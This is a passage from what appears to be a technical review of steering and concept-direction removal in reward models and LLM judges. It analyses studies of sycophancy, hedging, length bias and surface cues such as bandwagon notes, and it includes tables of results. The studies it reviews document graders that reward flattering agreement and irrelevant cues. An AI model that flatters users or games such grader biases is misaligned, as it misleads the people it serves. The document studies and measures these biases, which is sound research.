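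Steering with other concepts' directions can show whether the effect is specific to one concept. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) builds separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. In three language models, steering with each direction mainly changed the behaviour it was built for. As a further check in a grader, opposite concepts such as hedging and confidence should generally have slopes with opposite signs. If steering toward either one raises the score, the two directions probably share something else that the grader rewards.

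The direction must also separate pairs that researchers did not use to build it. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (Aamir and Bin Adil, 2026) looked for a direction that predicts when a model will abandon a correct answer under pressure. In a pilot with 52 conversations about 13 questions, the direction appeared to work, with an AUC of 0.81. On questions left out of the calculation, the AUC fell to 0.53, close to guessing. Each activation had 1,536 numbers, so a direction could separate almost any labelling of 52 examples. The same method perfectly detected whether the user had pushed back at all, so the failure was specific to capitulation. Larger samples raised the AUC on left-out questions to only 0.58 in one model and 0.55 in the other.

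Even a reliable direction can contain components that it shares with other concepts. Jain and colleagues found that their three kinds of sycophancy had a dominant direction in common. If $m$ is a shared direction of length one, researchers can remove it by replacing $v$ with

$$v - (v^\top m)\, m$$

and scaling the result back to length one. This can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a hedging direction consists of 0.8 of a shared direction and 0.6 of a perpendicular direction specific to hedging. If the slope is 2 along the shared direction and −1 along the specific one, the total is 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 1. Removing the shared direction changes the slope from 1 to −1.

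The right number depends on what the shared direction represents. If it represents length, researchers should remove it, but if it is part of what hedging means, removing it discards some of the concept. Kim and colleagues avoid having to choose a component to remove by using relative directions. They train the classifier to separate two related concepts directly, such as brown and black hair, so it is less likely to rely on what the two have in common.

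Researchers should also check that the steered model still works, which they can do by reading the output if the model writes text. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) selects only doses at which the text has an average coherence score of at least 75. Readable output can still be misleading. For example, when researchers steered a small Gemma model towards "evil" in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), the LLM judge counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evidence of the concept.

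A reward model still returns a score when the dose has badly distorted its activations. To detect this, researchers can check whether the model still scores clearly correct answers above clearly incorrect ones, and whether its scores still vary between answers. A sharp fall in ranking accuracy or in the spread of scores would mean the dose is too large. Without normalisation, however, steering after the last layer leaves every ranking unchanged, so the model would pass the ranking check at any dose.

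### Activations that real text never produces

Steering may create activations that no text would produce, and the grader's response to them might not matter in ordinary use. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) tested three common types of intervention, including mean-difference vectors. In each case, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other.

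They also built a small network in which the shift matters. A positive score means class A, and natural examples of class B score zero. In one case, adding the mean difference between the classes to a class B activation raised its score to 0.5, as expected of a successful intervention. But the entire increase came from a hidden unit that no natural example of either class activates, so the experiment changed the output in the right direction without showing how the network normally recognises class A.

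This objection is weaker for steering after the last layer of a reward model, where only normalisation and a linear head remain and there are no hidden units to switch on. At earlier layers, small doses reduce the risk because they are less likely to activate new units, but some risk remains because natural activations may hardly vary along the steered direction. It is reasonable to keep doses within the natural range, although the steered component may still not fit the rest of the activation.

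Some shifts are harmless because the rest of the network ignores them. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting the shifts it does not ignore and testing interventions in different contexts. Nadaf's software has a check for replaced activations that could be adapted to steering. It fits a Gaussian to activations from ordinary answers and flags any replaced activation more than 2 units from the centre in Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much activations normally vary in each direction. This threshold seems much too strict, because a typical point in a 4,096-dimensional Gaussian is about 64 units from the centre ($\sqrt{4096}$), so the check would flag ordinary answers too. It would be better to set the threshold using the distances of ordinary answers left out of the fit.

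### Directions that work for the wrong reason

Makelov and colleagues raised a related problem, in which a direction changes the output as predicted even though the model doesn't normally use it. Such a direction combines two unrelated parts. The first varies with the concept but doesn't affect the output, and the second can affect the output but normally stays constant. Copying the value along this direction from one input to another uses the variation in the first part to activate the second.

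Their simplest example is a network that copies its input $x$. It computes the hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and multiplies them by the weights $(0, 2, 1)$, so only the third value carries the input through to the output. Suppose the input is 1, and a researcher copies in the value from an input of 5 along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The hidden values become $(3, 2, 1)$ and the output is 5, the same as if the researcher had changed the third value to 5.

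Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, on sentences where the model must predict which of two people received something. Copying one learned direction inside an MLP reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47%, while copying the MLP's entire activation slightly increased it. After they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. They argue that the residual stream, where researchers usually steer, is less prone to the problem.

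Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They show that even the third value in the copying network, which carries the signal, fails the removal test. With inputs of 1 and 5, copying only the part of that direction that the output weights read gives 1.8 instead of 5. They regard the GPT-2 result as a failure to find anything, because the direction changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases.

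Their criticism of the test is convincing for a reward model's last layer. Without normalisation, directions perpendicular to the reward head $w$ don't affect the reward, and these make up 4,095 of the 4,096 dimensions. Removing the perpendicular part of any concept direction leaves a multiple of $w$, so the test can't distinguish good directions from bad ones at this layer.

Multiplying the slope by the natural dose doesn't solve the problem either. In the copying network, the misleading direction has a slope of $\sqrt{2}$ and a natural dose of $4/\sqrt{2}$. Their product is 4, which equals the change in output from 1 to 5. When the product matches the effect of an edit, that is evidence that the slope predicts the score on similar edits, but it does not prove that the grader uses that direction.

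How researchers choose the direction matters more. A direction trained to change the output as much as possible can include a part that stays constant between the examples, whereas a mean difference contains only what changes between them on average. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained one such direction in Qwen2.5-0.5B, and copying it changed the output about three times as much as copying the whole activation. Across their experiments, training directions to match the network's own effect instead of maximising the effect removed most of the excess. Trying several layers or sets of pairs and keeping the one with the steepest slope could exaggerate a grader's bias in the same way, so researchers should make these choices before they look at the scores.

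## What steering has shown, and where it disagrees with text edits

In *reward-lens*, Nadaf steered two reward models along six concept directions and used the same models to score small sets of edited answers. On one of the models, steering and text edits gave opposite signs for length, confidence and agreement. A larger study of LLM judges found that the two methods largely agreed, but its researchers built the directions from the same kinds of edits they used for the comparison.

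### Six concepts in two reward models

Nadaf tested Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM, adding each direction after the last layer. The table gives each direction's cosine with the reward head and its steering slope in the model's own reward units. The percentages, which are not in the paper, are each slope divided by the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers to helpfulness prompts. That gap was 6.4 units for Skywork and 0.08 for ArmoRM.

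| Concept | Skywork cosine | Skywork slope | Share of gap | ArmoRM cosine | ArmoRM slope | Share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.340 | +1.002 | 16% | 0.074 | +0.0034 | 4% |
| Verbosity | 0.323 | +0.911 | 14% | −0.052 | −0.0032 | −4% |
| Helpfulness | 0.290 | +0.847 | 13% | 0.080 | +0.0079 | 10% |
| Formality | 0.287 | +0.825 | 13% | 0.047 | +0.0040 | 5% |
| Confidence | 0.261 | +0.766 | 12% | 0.062 | +0.0063 | 8% |
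| Hedging | 0.245 | +0.711 | 11% | 0.080 | +0.0063 | 8% |

For Skywork, steering provides almost no information beyond the cosines. The ratio of slope to cosine is nearly constant (2.82 to 2.95), so the cosines and one steering experiment would have been enough to predict the other five slopes.

On ArmoRM the same ratio of slope to cosine varies more than twofold, from 0.046 for agreement to 0.102 for confidence. Nadaf's cosines use a plain average of ArmoRM's objectives, whereas the steered score uses the model's actual mixture, so steering adds information that the cosines lack. For example, agreement has a larger cosine than confidence but only about half the slope.

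Nadaf describes ArmoRM's response as about 1% as large as Skywork's. Most of this difference comes from the scoring scale, since ArmoRM's ordinary score gaps are also about 80 times smaller. Relative to each model's ordinary gaps, steering helpfulness by one unit has a similar effect on both models (13% and 10%), while steering agreement by one unit moves Skywork nearly four times as much as ArmoRM. This comparison is still rough, because one unit may change one model's activations more than the other's.

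Nadaf also writes that Skywork's reward contains a "near-pure linear copy" of the agreement direction. The cosine between that direction and the reward head is 0.34, which is too small to support this claim, because only 12% of the direction's squared length lies along the reward head.

### Confidence and hedging both raise the score

In Nadaf's results, steering toward confidence and steering toward hedging both raise the score on both models, even though the two concepts are close to opposites. The two directions probably share a component that has little to do with certainty.

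Two directions can both raise the score while sharing only a small component along the reward head. Two directions with Skywork's cosines of 0.261 and 0.245 to the reward head could still point almost opposite ways, with a cosine as low as −0.87 between them.

Subtracting the hedging direction from the confidence direction cancels whatever the two share equally. Their slopes also subtract, so moving from hedging towards confidence has a slope of 0.766 − 0.711 = 0.055 on Skywork. On ArmoRM the difference is zero to the precision that Nadaf reports. Scaling the combined vector back to length one would change the Skywork figure, but the figure would stay small unless the two directions were nearly identical. Measured this way, neither reward model scores confident answers much differently from hedged ones.

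All six slopes are positive on Skywork, so the shared component may be something general, such as fuller or better-written examples. Nadaf also built directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and their pairwise cosines on Skywork were 0.53 to 0.92. Some overlap is natural because every pair contrasts a preferred answer with a rejected one. The cosines among the six concept directions would be more informative, but Nadaf does not report them.

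### Text probes on the same reward models

Nadaf's text probes compare two versions of an answer that differ in one attribute. The table reports the results as Cohen's d, the average change in score divided by the standard deviation of the changes. A positive value means the reward model scored the longer, more confident, more formatted or more flattering version higher. The last two columns repeat the slope of the closest concept.

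| Text probe | Pairs | Skywork d | ArmoRM d | Skywork slope | ArmoRM slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same content at three to four times the length | 3 | −1.13 | −0.02 | +0.911 (verbosity) | −0.0032 |
| Authoritative instead of hedged | 2 | −2.08 | +2.40 | +0.766 (confidence) | +0.0063 |
| Flattering agreement with a false claim instead of an honest correction | 2 | −5.82 | −11.92 | +1.002 (agreement) | +0.0034 |
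| Markdown instead of plain prose | 2 | −0.95 | +0.91 | none | none |

Steering and text edits give opposite signs in all three comparisons on Skywork, but only for agreement on ArmoRM. The result for confidence depends partly on which concept we choose. Skywork preferred the hedged version in the text probe, which contradicts the positive slope for confidence but fits the positive slope for hedging. Because both slopes are positive, one of them would contradict the probe whichever version Skywork preferred.

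The probes are also very small. With two pairs, a d as large as −5.82 means only that the two changes in score were similar. Changes of −0.88 and −1.12 would give about that value, and so would changes a hundred times smaller. A t-test on the sycophancy probe gives a p-value of about 0.08 for Skywork and 0.04 for ArmoRM. For Skywork's other three probes, the p-values are between about 0.2 and 0.4. Nadaf acknowledges the problem and recommends at least 30 pairs per probe.

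Larger tests sometimes disagree with the probes. RM-Bench found that what appears to be an earlier release of the same Skywork model gives higher scores to detailed, formatted answers. That fits the positive slope for verbosity better than the negative results from the length and formatting probes.

### Agreement and flattery

Nadaf explains the conflict over agreement by saying that Skywork rewards substantive agreement, which goes with being correct, and penalises flattery. This is possible, since *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* was able to steer genuine and sycophantic agreement separately. But it steered models that write answers, and a reward model may not separate the same concepts.

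The explanation also covers only one of the three conflicts. It does not explain why Skywork's slopes for verbosity and confidence are positive when its text probes for both are negative.

A simpler explanation for all three is that steering and text edits seem to conflict mostly because they used different small sets of texts. Steering after the last layer largely repeats what scoring the pairs used to build the direction would show, so a positive slope for agreement means roughly that Skywork scored the agreeable examples in those pairs higher than the other examples. The sycophancy probe used different pairs, and Skywork scored the agreeable examples in those lower.

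The texts could differ as Nadaf suggests if the agreement pairs mostly show agreement with true statements. Similarly, the longer examples in the verbosity pairs could add information, whereas the length probe repeats the same content. Or the positive examples could be better answers in all six sets. Nadaf does not report how many pairs each direction was computed from, but anyone with the software could read the pairs and score them directly.

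To test Nadaf's explanation for agreement, researchers could build one direction from prompts where the user is right and another from prompts where the user is wrong. If the explanation is correct, the first direction should raise Skywork's score and the second should lower it, including on new pairs. Researchers should also steer at earlier layers, so that later layers process the change. This may not work. In related work reviewed by Aamir and Bin Adil, researchers could detect sycophancy in the residual stream of a chat model, but steering worked only in a few attention heads in the middle layers.

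The question matters because Nadaf suggests agreement as a candidate to remove from Skywork's reward head. If the text probe is correct, the model already penalises flattery, and the edit could remove a useful preference for answers that agree with users when they are right.

### Surface cues that move LLM judges

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on LLM judges that score answers from 1 to 10. They collected an answer to each of 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks, then applied seven surface cues to every answer, each in a favourable and an unfavourable version. The table shows how the average score from Llama-3.1-8B changed from its baseline of 5.84.

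| Cue | Favourable version | Change | Unfavourable version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon | Note that most reviewers liked the answer | −0.46 | Note that few reviewers liked it | −1.56 |
| Diversity | Note that an LGBTQ+ advocate wrote it | −0.19 | Note that a known extremist wrote it | −0.94 |
| Authority | Added academic citation | +0.02 | "Citation needed" markers and a note that sources are missing | −0.79 |
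| Verbosity | A few extra phrases | +0.16 | Shorter wording | −0.60 |
| Refinement | Note that the answer was carefully revised | +0.77 | Note that it is unreviewed AI output | −0.57 |
| Prestige | "GPT-4:" before the answer | +0.01 | "GPT-2:" before the answer | −0.38 |
| Sentiment | More scholarly wording | +0.17 | More emotional wording | −0.07 |

Human raters compared 250 edited answers with their originals for each cue except prestige. On average, they rated the two within 0.06 points of equal quality on a five-point scale, so the judge's larger score changes are hard to justify by quality. The other six judges showed a similar pattern. Unfavourable cues lowered the average score by between 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for Qwen3-14B.

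Xu and colleagues compare the asymmetry to negativity bias in people, because judges penalise bad cues more than they reward good ones. But adding any note may itself lower the score. If the two bandwagon notes are equally strong, splitting their effects in the same way as for the rewritten conference papers attributes 0.55 points to the message and −1.01 to the presence of a note. Adding a neutral note, such as one giving the date of the answer, would test this.

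The asymmetry also limits how well a single slope can describe the reward model's response. A straight line through zero predicts that equal moves in opposite directions change the score by equal and opposite amounts. For verbosity, shortening the answer lowered the score almost four times as much as lengthening it raised it, although the edits may not have been equally large. For bandwagon, both versions lowered the score.

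The effects varied between subjects too. The unfavourable bandwagon note cost 2.46 points on commonsense questions but only 1.03 on biomedical ones.

### Steering a judge towards bias

To find a direction for each cue, Xu and colleagues subtracted the judge's activations for the original answer from its activations for the edited one, at the token just before the score. They summarised these differences by their average or by their main axis of variation. They also trained classifiers to separate edited from original answers. For the five cues they analysed in detail, the main axis explained 39% to 47% of the variation in the differences, so a single direction leaves out more than half of it. The first five axes together explained 84% to 89%.

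They then steered Llama-3.1-8B along each direction while it scored unedited answers. For each cue, they searched for the largest dose at which at least 93% of outputs were still valid scores and the ranking of the answers stayed at least as close to the original as it did after a text edit.

The table shows how far each method moved the scores, measured by Wasserstein distance. The distance would be 1 if every score moved one point in the same direction. The standard text edit uses the usual wording of the cue. For the matched edit, the researchers varied the cue's strength, for example by changing the percentage of satisfied reviewers or inserting more markers, and chose the strongest version that preserved the ranking as well as steering did.

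| Cue | Standard text edit | Matched text edit | Steering | Directions for other cues | Random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon (unfavourable) | 1.66 | 2.18 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Diversity (unfavourable) | 1.45 | 1.72 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Authority (unfavourable) | 0.78 | 1.05 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Verbosity (unfavourable) | 0.61 | 0.91 | 1.46 | not tested | 0.19 |
| Refinement (unfavourable) | 0.59 | 0.78 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
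| Refinement (favourable) | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.85 | not tested | 0.14 |

Steering and text edits rank the six cues in the same order, but steering moves the scores 45% to 60% more than the matched edits do. This is the best evidence so far that steering a grader can show which cues affect it most.

Some of the agreement comes from the design, though. Each direction summarises what the text edit did to the activations, so it should push the score the same way. The rule for choosing the dose also depends on the text edit. The bandwagon edit disrupted the ranking most, so the rule allowed steering to disrupt it most too, and at the chosen dose the correlation between steered and original scores was only 0.58.

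A large enough steering dose can exceed the effect of any text, so steering's larger effect does not make it a better measurement. A researcher who wants to know how a judge responds to a bandwagon note needs the effect of a realistic note. To compare the two fairly, Xu and colleagues would need to steer by the natural dose, which is the distance the edit itself moves the activations along the direction, and check whether the score changes by the same amount.

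### Random and swapped directions

Random directions of the same length, applied at the same dose, moved the scores far less. The average effect of the cue's own direction was 6 to 11 times that of five random directions, and 3 to 7 times that of the strongest of the five. This rules out the size of the push alone as the explanation for the effect.

As a stricter control, Xu and colleagues replaced each cue's direction with the directions for three other cues. These had about 40% to 45% of the effect of the cue's own direction, several times the effect of random directions. The researchers conclude that the cues share part of their effect and that the rest is specific to each cue.

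The conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison for authority mixes different methods and layers. The swapped vectors use the main axis of variation at the last layer, whereas the 1.62 figure comes from a classifier direction one layer earlier. The best main-axis direction for authority reached only 0.84, not far above the 0.71 from swapped directions.

The shared part could also simply represent the presence of a note, since all four unfavourable edits in this test append a bracketed note to the answer. The edits' directions may also share a push towards a lower score because of how the researchers selected their examples.

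### Directions fitted to cases where the score moved

Xu and colleagues built their directions only from answers whose score changed by at least two points in the expected direction. They argue that if a cue doesn't change the score, there is no bias to explain. Selecting answers this way makes sense for studying how a judge fails, but it means the directions can't be used to estimate how sensitive the judge is on average.

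If a cue lowers 5% of scores by 2 points and leaves the rest unchanged, the average score falls by 0.1 points, but a direction fitted only to the affected answers reflects a 2-point fall. In practice, emotional wording lowered the average score by only 0.07 points, but the researchers still found enough large falls to analyse how it moves the activations.

The selection also makes part of the steering result circular. In every selected case with an unfavourable cue, the judge went on to give a score at least two points lower. Its activations just before the score must therefore differ in ways that lower the number, whatever the cue. Five of the six strongest results come from steering at the last layer, after which the model only converts activations into output probabilities. Steering there can lower the score by making lower numbers more probable, even if the direction doesn't represent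 reviewers or citations.

The researchers could estimate average sensitivity by building the directions from all edited answers, including those whose scores stayed the same, and applying them to new answers at the natural dose.

### Steering back towards the original score

Subtracting the direction from edited answers gives better evidence, because it worked best at layers 24 to 29, where later layers still had to process the change. Xu and colleagues found that it removed 62% of the gap between the biased and original scores for authority, 61% for bandwagon and 52% for refinement. On answers they had not used to build the directions, the figures fell to 54%, 51% and 45%. That test still covered only answers whose scores had dropped by at least two points.

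For comparison, a language model rewrote the edited answers more neutrally, which removed only 9% to 15% of the distance. When both methods had to reach a rank correlation of at least 0.85, steering removed 38% to 45% of the distance and rewriting removed 6% to 10%.

This comparison is more relevant to defending a judge than to measuring its bias, because the rewriter did not know which cue the researchers had added. Someone who did know could delete the bandwagon note and restore the original answer. If the judge always gives the same score to the same text, this would restore the original score too. A researcher measuring bias always has the unedited version.

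### Predicting which scores will fall

Xu and colleagues also used the directions to predict which edited answers would lose at least one point. They projected the judge's activations onto the bias directions at every layer and trained a logistic regression on these projections. The regression reached an AUC of 0.82 on three benchmarks held out of training. GPT-4o-mini, which read the edited answer and predicted whether a judge would mark it down, reached about 0.63 on the full test set and 0.62 on those three benchmarks.

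The AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.83 regardless of which three benchmarks were left out. A more flexible model did better on familiar benchmarks, but its AUC fell to 0.75 on new ones, so the projections seem to be what transfers.

The gap between 0.82 and 0.63 is between two predictors that don't use steering, so it doesn't show how steering compares with text edits. A researcher who edited the text would see the fall directly by scoring both versions. The comparison also favours the activations, because the regression was trained on labelled examples from this judge, while GPT-4o-mini had no training examples and was not told which judge it was predicting.

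A text classifier trained on the same labels would be a fairer baseline. So would the judge's own score for the edited answer, which can be read without access to the model's activations. An answer that scores 2 has probably lost more in the edit than one that scores 8, and activations recorded just before the score probably contain much of the same information as the score itself.

### Changing features in a preference model

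An earlier project, Riggs and Brinkmann's 2024 forum post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, compared text edits with internal changes on the same reward model. The model, which was built on GPT-J and trained on HH-RLHF, is called a preference model in the post, an older name for a reward model. They trained sparse autoencoders, each with about 32,000 features, on six of its layers. They used a quick approximation to pick out the 300 features with the largest apparent effects on the score, then removed those features one at a time to measure the real effects.

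The researchers used the features to suggest text edits. One feature responded to "I don't know", and removing that feature when the reward model scored an answer containing the phrase raised the score from 4.79 to 6.02. In their own test cases, the model scored "I don't know" below an irrelevant statement that Paris is the capital of France. Using other features, they found that the model penalised web addresses and rewarded an added "Thank you. No problem!"

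In the result closest to sycophancy, answers to several simple factual questions scored much higher when the assistant said that it was wrong and the user was right. Removing three features for phrases such as "I stand corrected" reversed only part of the increase. With web addresses, removing the five strongest features also closed only part of the gap.

Here the two methods agree on the sign of the effect but not its size. The difference could come from features the autoencoders did not find, or from other changes in the text. Riggs points out that someone who shortens an answer may also delete the full stop at the end, and punctuation affected this model's scores. Looking at which features an edit adds or removes can reveal such side effects, so activations are useful for checking text edits as well as replacing them.

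A reader of the post asked whether the features were necessary, since researchers can also look at high-scoring answers, guess what they have in common and edit the text to check. Another reader found that, in the training data, web addresses starting with "https://" appeared only in the rejected answer in 940 pairs and only in the preferred answer in 199. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165. The same reader suggested that the model might behave more sensibly on ordinary answers than on the invented ones, which is again the problem of unrealistic edits. Riggs also reported that features for films and famous people seemed to affect the score, but editing the text to use them did not work.

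Later projects have applied sparse autoencoders to newer reward models. In *SAFER*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) used them to find features behind safety preferences. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for features that make a reward model's preferences inconsistent across paraphrases of an answer. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model whose head takes such features as input, so developers can change its preferences by editing the head's weights. If the head computes a weighted sum of the features, each weight is the slope for that feature and can be found without steering.

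### Testing slopes against human edits

None of these studies checks whether a slope predicts how a particular answer's score will change when a person edits the answer. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) provides a dataset for this kind of test on models that predict the star ratings of restaurant reviews.

Paid workers rewrote 2,299 real restaurant reviews as if one part of the visit had been different: the food, the service, the noise or the ambience. An editor might make the food good, make it bad or remove any mention of it. The dataset contains 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people checked each edit, and five gave each text a star rating.

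The difference between a model's predictions for the original and edited reviews is the true effect of the edit on that model. Abraham and colleagues then asked several methods to estimate the effect without seeing the edited text, and measured the average error over individual reviews. The methods included close relatives of most of the measurements discussed so far:

| Method | How it estimates the effect | Closest measurement for a grader |
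|---|---|---|
| CONEXP | Compares average predictions for reviews with and without the concept | Reward gap |
| S-Learner | Fits a regression on all four concepts | Regression with several features |
| TCAV | Multiplies the gradient by a concept direction | Steering slope |
| INLP | Removes the concept from the activations | Removal of a direction |

Abraham and colleagues also tried a simple baseline. For each edit, it finds another real review whose food, service, noise and ambience match those of the edited version, and uses the model's prediction for that review. They report that most of the methods could not beat this baseline.

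A slope is at a disadvantage in this test because it gives the same estimate for every edit to the same concept. In one of their illustrative reviews, rated 4, calling the lobster terrible lowers the rating to 2, while leaving the lobster out lowers it to 3, so one slope can't be right for both. Multiplying the slope by the natural dose would account for the size of each edit, but this requires the activations for the edited text, and anyone who has those can usually get the new score as well.

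The dose would therefore have to come from another source, such as the average distance that similar edits moved other answers. The same test would work for a grader. People could edit a policy's answers to be more hedged or more agreeable. Researchers could then compare each change in score with two predictions, one from the slope and average dose and the other from a matched, unedited answer. If the slope doesn't give more accurate predictions than the matched answer, there is little reason to prefer steering for estimating the size of a bias.

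## Removing a concept direction from the grader

If a grader penalises hedging because of how it represents hedging, deleting that representation should end the penalty. Researchers do this by subtracting the part of each activation that lies along the concept direction, whereas steering adds the direction. They then check whether the bias has shrunk and whether the grader still scores good answers above bad ones.

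Fein and colleagues remove a direction $p$ of length one from the final hidden state $h$ with the formula

$$h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength. At a strength of 1, nothing is left along $p$, and the operation is a null-space projection. At 0.5, half of the component remains. Above 1, the component returns with the opposite sign.

The two-number hedging example from the introduction to concept directions shows how this works. The hedged average was (4, 1), the plain average was (1, −3), and the direction was (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the reward head has weights (−1, 0.5) and adds 5.

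| Strength | Hedged activation | Plain activation | Hedged score | Plain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (4, 1) | (1, −3) | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | (3.04, −0.28) | (1.54, −2.28) | 1.82 | 2.32 |
| 1 | (2.08, −1.56) | (2.08, −1.56) | 2.14 | 2.14 |
| 1.5 | (1.12, −2.84) | (2.62, −0.84) | 2.46 | 1.96 |

At a strength of 1, the two averages are equal because they differed only along $p$. With a linear reward head, removing a difference-of-means direction always closes the average score gap on the pairs used to compute that direction, so a meaningful test needs answers outside those pairs.

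Steering adds the same vector to every answer, whereas removal subtracts more from answers that have more of the concept. Removal can therefore change which answer scores highest, even when applied after the last layer. If the reward head $w$ is applied directly to the activation $h$, removal changes the score by $-\alpha\,(p^\top h)(w^\top p)$, where $p^\top h$ is the answer's component along the concept direction $p$ and $w^\top p$ is the steering slope. Replacing the reward head with $w - \alpha\,(w^\top p)\,p$ gives the same scores as removal without changing the activations.

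The formula also implies that removing the direction of $w$ would give every answer the same score. This would remove every bias, but the grader could no longer tell good answers from bad ones, so the disappearance of a bias proves little by itself.

### Length and hedging

Fein and colleagues built a length direction for each reward model from padded and concise correct solutions to GSM8K problems. The table shows how padding changed the rate at which each model scored the correct solution above an incorrect one, before and after the direction was removed at full strength. The last column is calculated from the other two.

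| Reward model | Effect of padding before (points) | Effect after (points) | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +34.2 | +0.8 | 98% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | −11.8 | −3.0 | 75% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | −13.9 | −3.1 | 78% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −25.0 | −6.4 | 74% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | −7.5 | −5.5 | 27% |

Removing the direction changed accuracy on concise solutions by less than a point in the four newer models, so they still distinguished correct solutions from incorrect ones about as well as before. Most of Skywork-Llama-8B's penalty for padding remained. Removal closes the average gap between padded and concise scores, but if padded scores also vary more from problem to problem, more padded solutions than concise ones will still score below the incorrect solution.

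RewardBench 2 is a harder test because it covers much more than school mathematics. The Spearman correlation between length and score fell from 0.611 to 0.067 for DeBERTa. It rose from 0.267 to 0.305 for Skywork-Llama-8B and from 0.369 to 0.441 for Allen AI's model, although only the rise for Allen AI's model was clearly larger than chance.

Fein and colleagues expected these rises because the newer models penalised padding, so removing the penalty should raise the scores of long answers. But these models' scores already rose with length on RewardBench 2, so a developer aiming for zero correlation would have moved further from it by removing the direction. The direction captures padding in solved maths problems, and the correlation on RewardBench 2 mostly comes from something else.

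Removing the length direction lowered mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. The claim that this did no serious damage rests on a statistical test that allowed a loss of up to 5 points, which is about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard. Allen AI's model lost 1.9 points. DeBERTa started at 26.4%, and guessing among four answers gives about 25%, so its accuracy had little room to fall before reaching chance.

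Removing the hedging direction worked better. Before removal, a hedge lowered accuracy by an average of 9.4 to 30.6 points. Afterwards, its average effect was within 2 points of zero in the four newer models, while in DeBERTa it raised accuracy by 3.6 points, a slight overcorrection. The plain wrong answer had usually beaten the hedged correct one in 15 combinations of model and question set, and this fell to three.

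Removal also revealed a useful pattern that the flat penalty had hidden. On PlausibleQA, Skywork-Llama-8B now favoured the hedged answer mainly on questions it ranked incorrectly, where a hedge is appropriate. Before removal, it scored the plain correct answer above the hedged one for 98.8% of the questions it ranked correctly and 87.2% of those it ranked incorrectly. After removal, the figures were 74.3% and 23.1%. On GSM8K-MC the difference was much smaller, at 59.9% and 50.8%.

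Removing the hedging direction also had some effect on how the grader judged ordinary answers. On RewardBench 2, it changed the preferred answer in 257 cases. GPT-5.1 rated the newly preferred answers 3.29 out of 10 for uncertainty on average, compared with 2.40 for the previously preferred ones.

Removing a concept direction can shrink a reward model's score gaps while barely changing its ranking accuracy. In one of the Skywork models, removing the hedging direction cut the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers from 20.2 to 5.2, while accuracy changed by less than a point. Gaps a quarter of their former size would have a much weaker effect on a policy during training unless developers also reduced the KL penalty.

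### Removal at different strengths

For stated confidence, Fein and colleagues built a direction for each of the low, medium and high confidence labels. They removed all three at varying strengths, which shows how the effect depends on strength. The table gives the resulting Spearman correlation between the label a model preferred and whether it had ranked the answers to that question correctly.

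| Reward model | Strength 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

For Skywork-Qwen-8B, fully removing the component doubles the correlation, but subtracting 1.5 times the component eliminates it. A likely reason is that the original model favors the high label for too many answers, while at 1.5 the reversed component makes it favor the low label for nearly all of them, so in both cases the label depends too little on the answer. The correlation is highest where the fixed preference roughly cancels and the label depends mainly on the model's understanding of the question.

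The two Llama-based models were better calibrated to begin with, and fully removing their confidence directions made their calibration worse. Those directions probably carry useful information along with the bias.

The curve near zero removal strength is a poor guide to the rest of it. For Allen AI's model, extending the first step in a straight line predicts a correlation of 0.393 at full strength, but the measured correlation is 0.102. A steering slope has the same limitation when developers use it to decide how much of a direction to remove.

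### Why sycophancy resisted

For sycophancy, Fein and colleagues built the direction from answers that repeat the user's suggestion and answers that give a different one. They then measured harmful agreement, where a wrong suggestion leads the model to change a correct answer, and useful agreement, where a correct suggestion leads it to correct a wrong one. The table gives simple averages over the four question sets, calculated from their results.

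| Reward model | Harmful agreement before | After | Useful agreement before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3% | 64.4% | 43.5% | 29.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6% | 34.8% | 47.3% | 25.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8% | 18.3% | 43.6% | 25.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9% | 50.1% | 81.8% | 28.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3% | 24.5% | 39.2% | 26.5% |

Across the five models, harmful agreement fell by about 6 points and useful agreement by about 24. Allen AI's model did worst. On GSM8K-MC, its harmful agreement rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, while its useful agreement fell from 96.3% to 27.6%.

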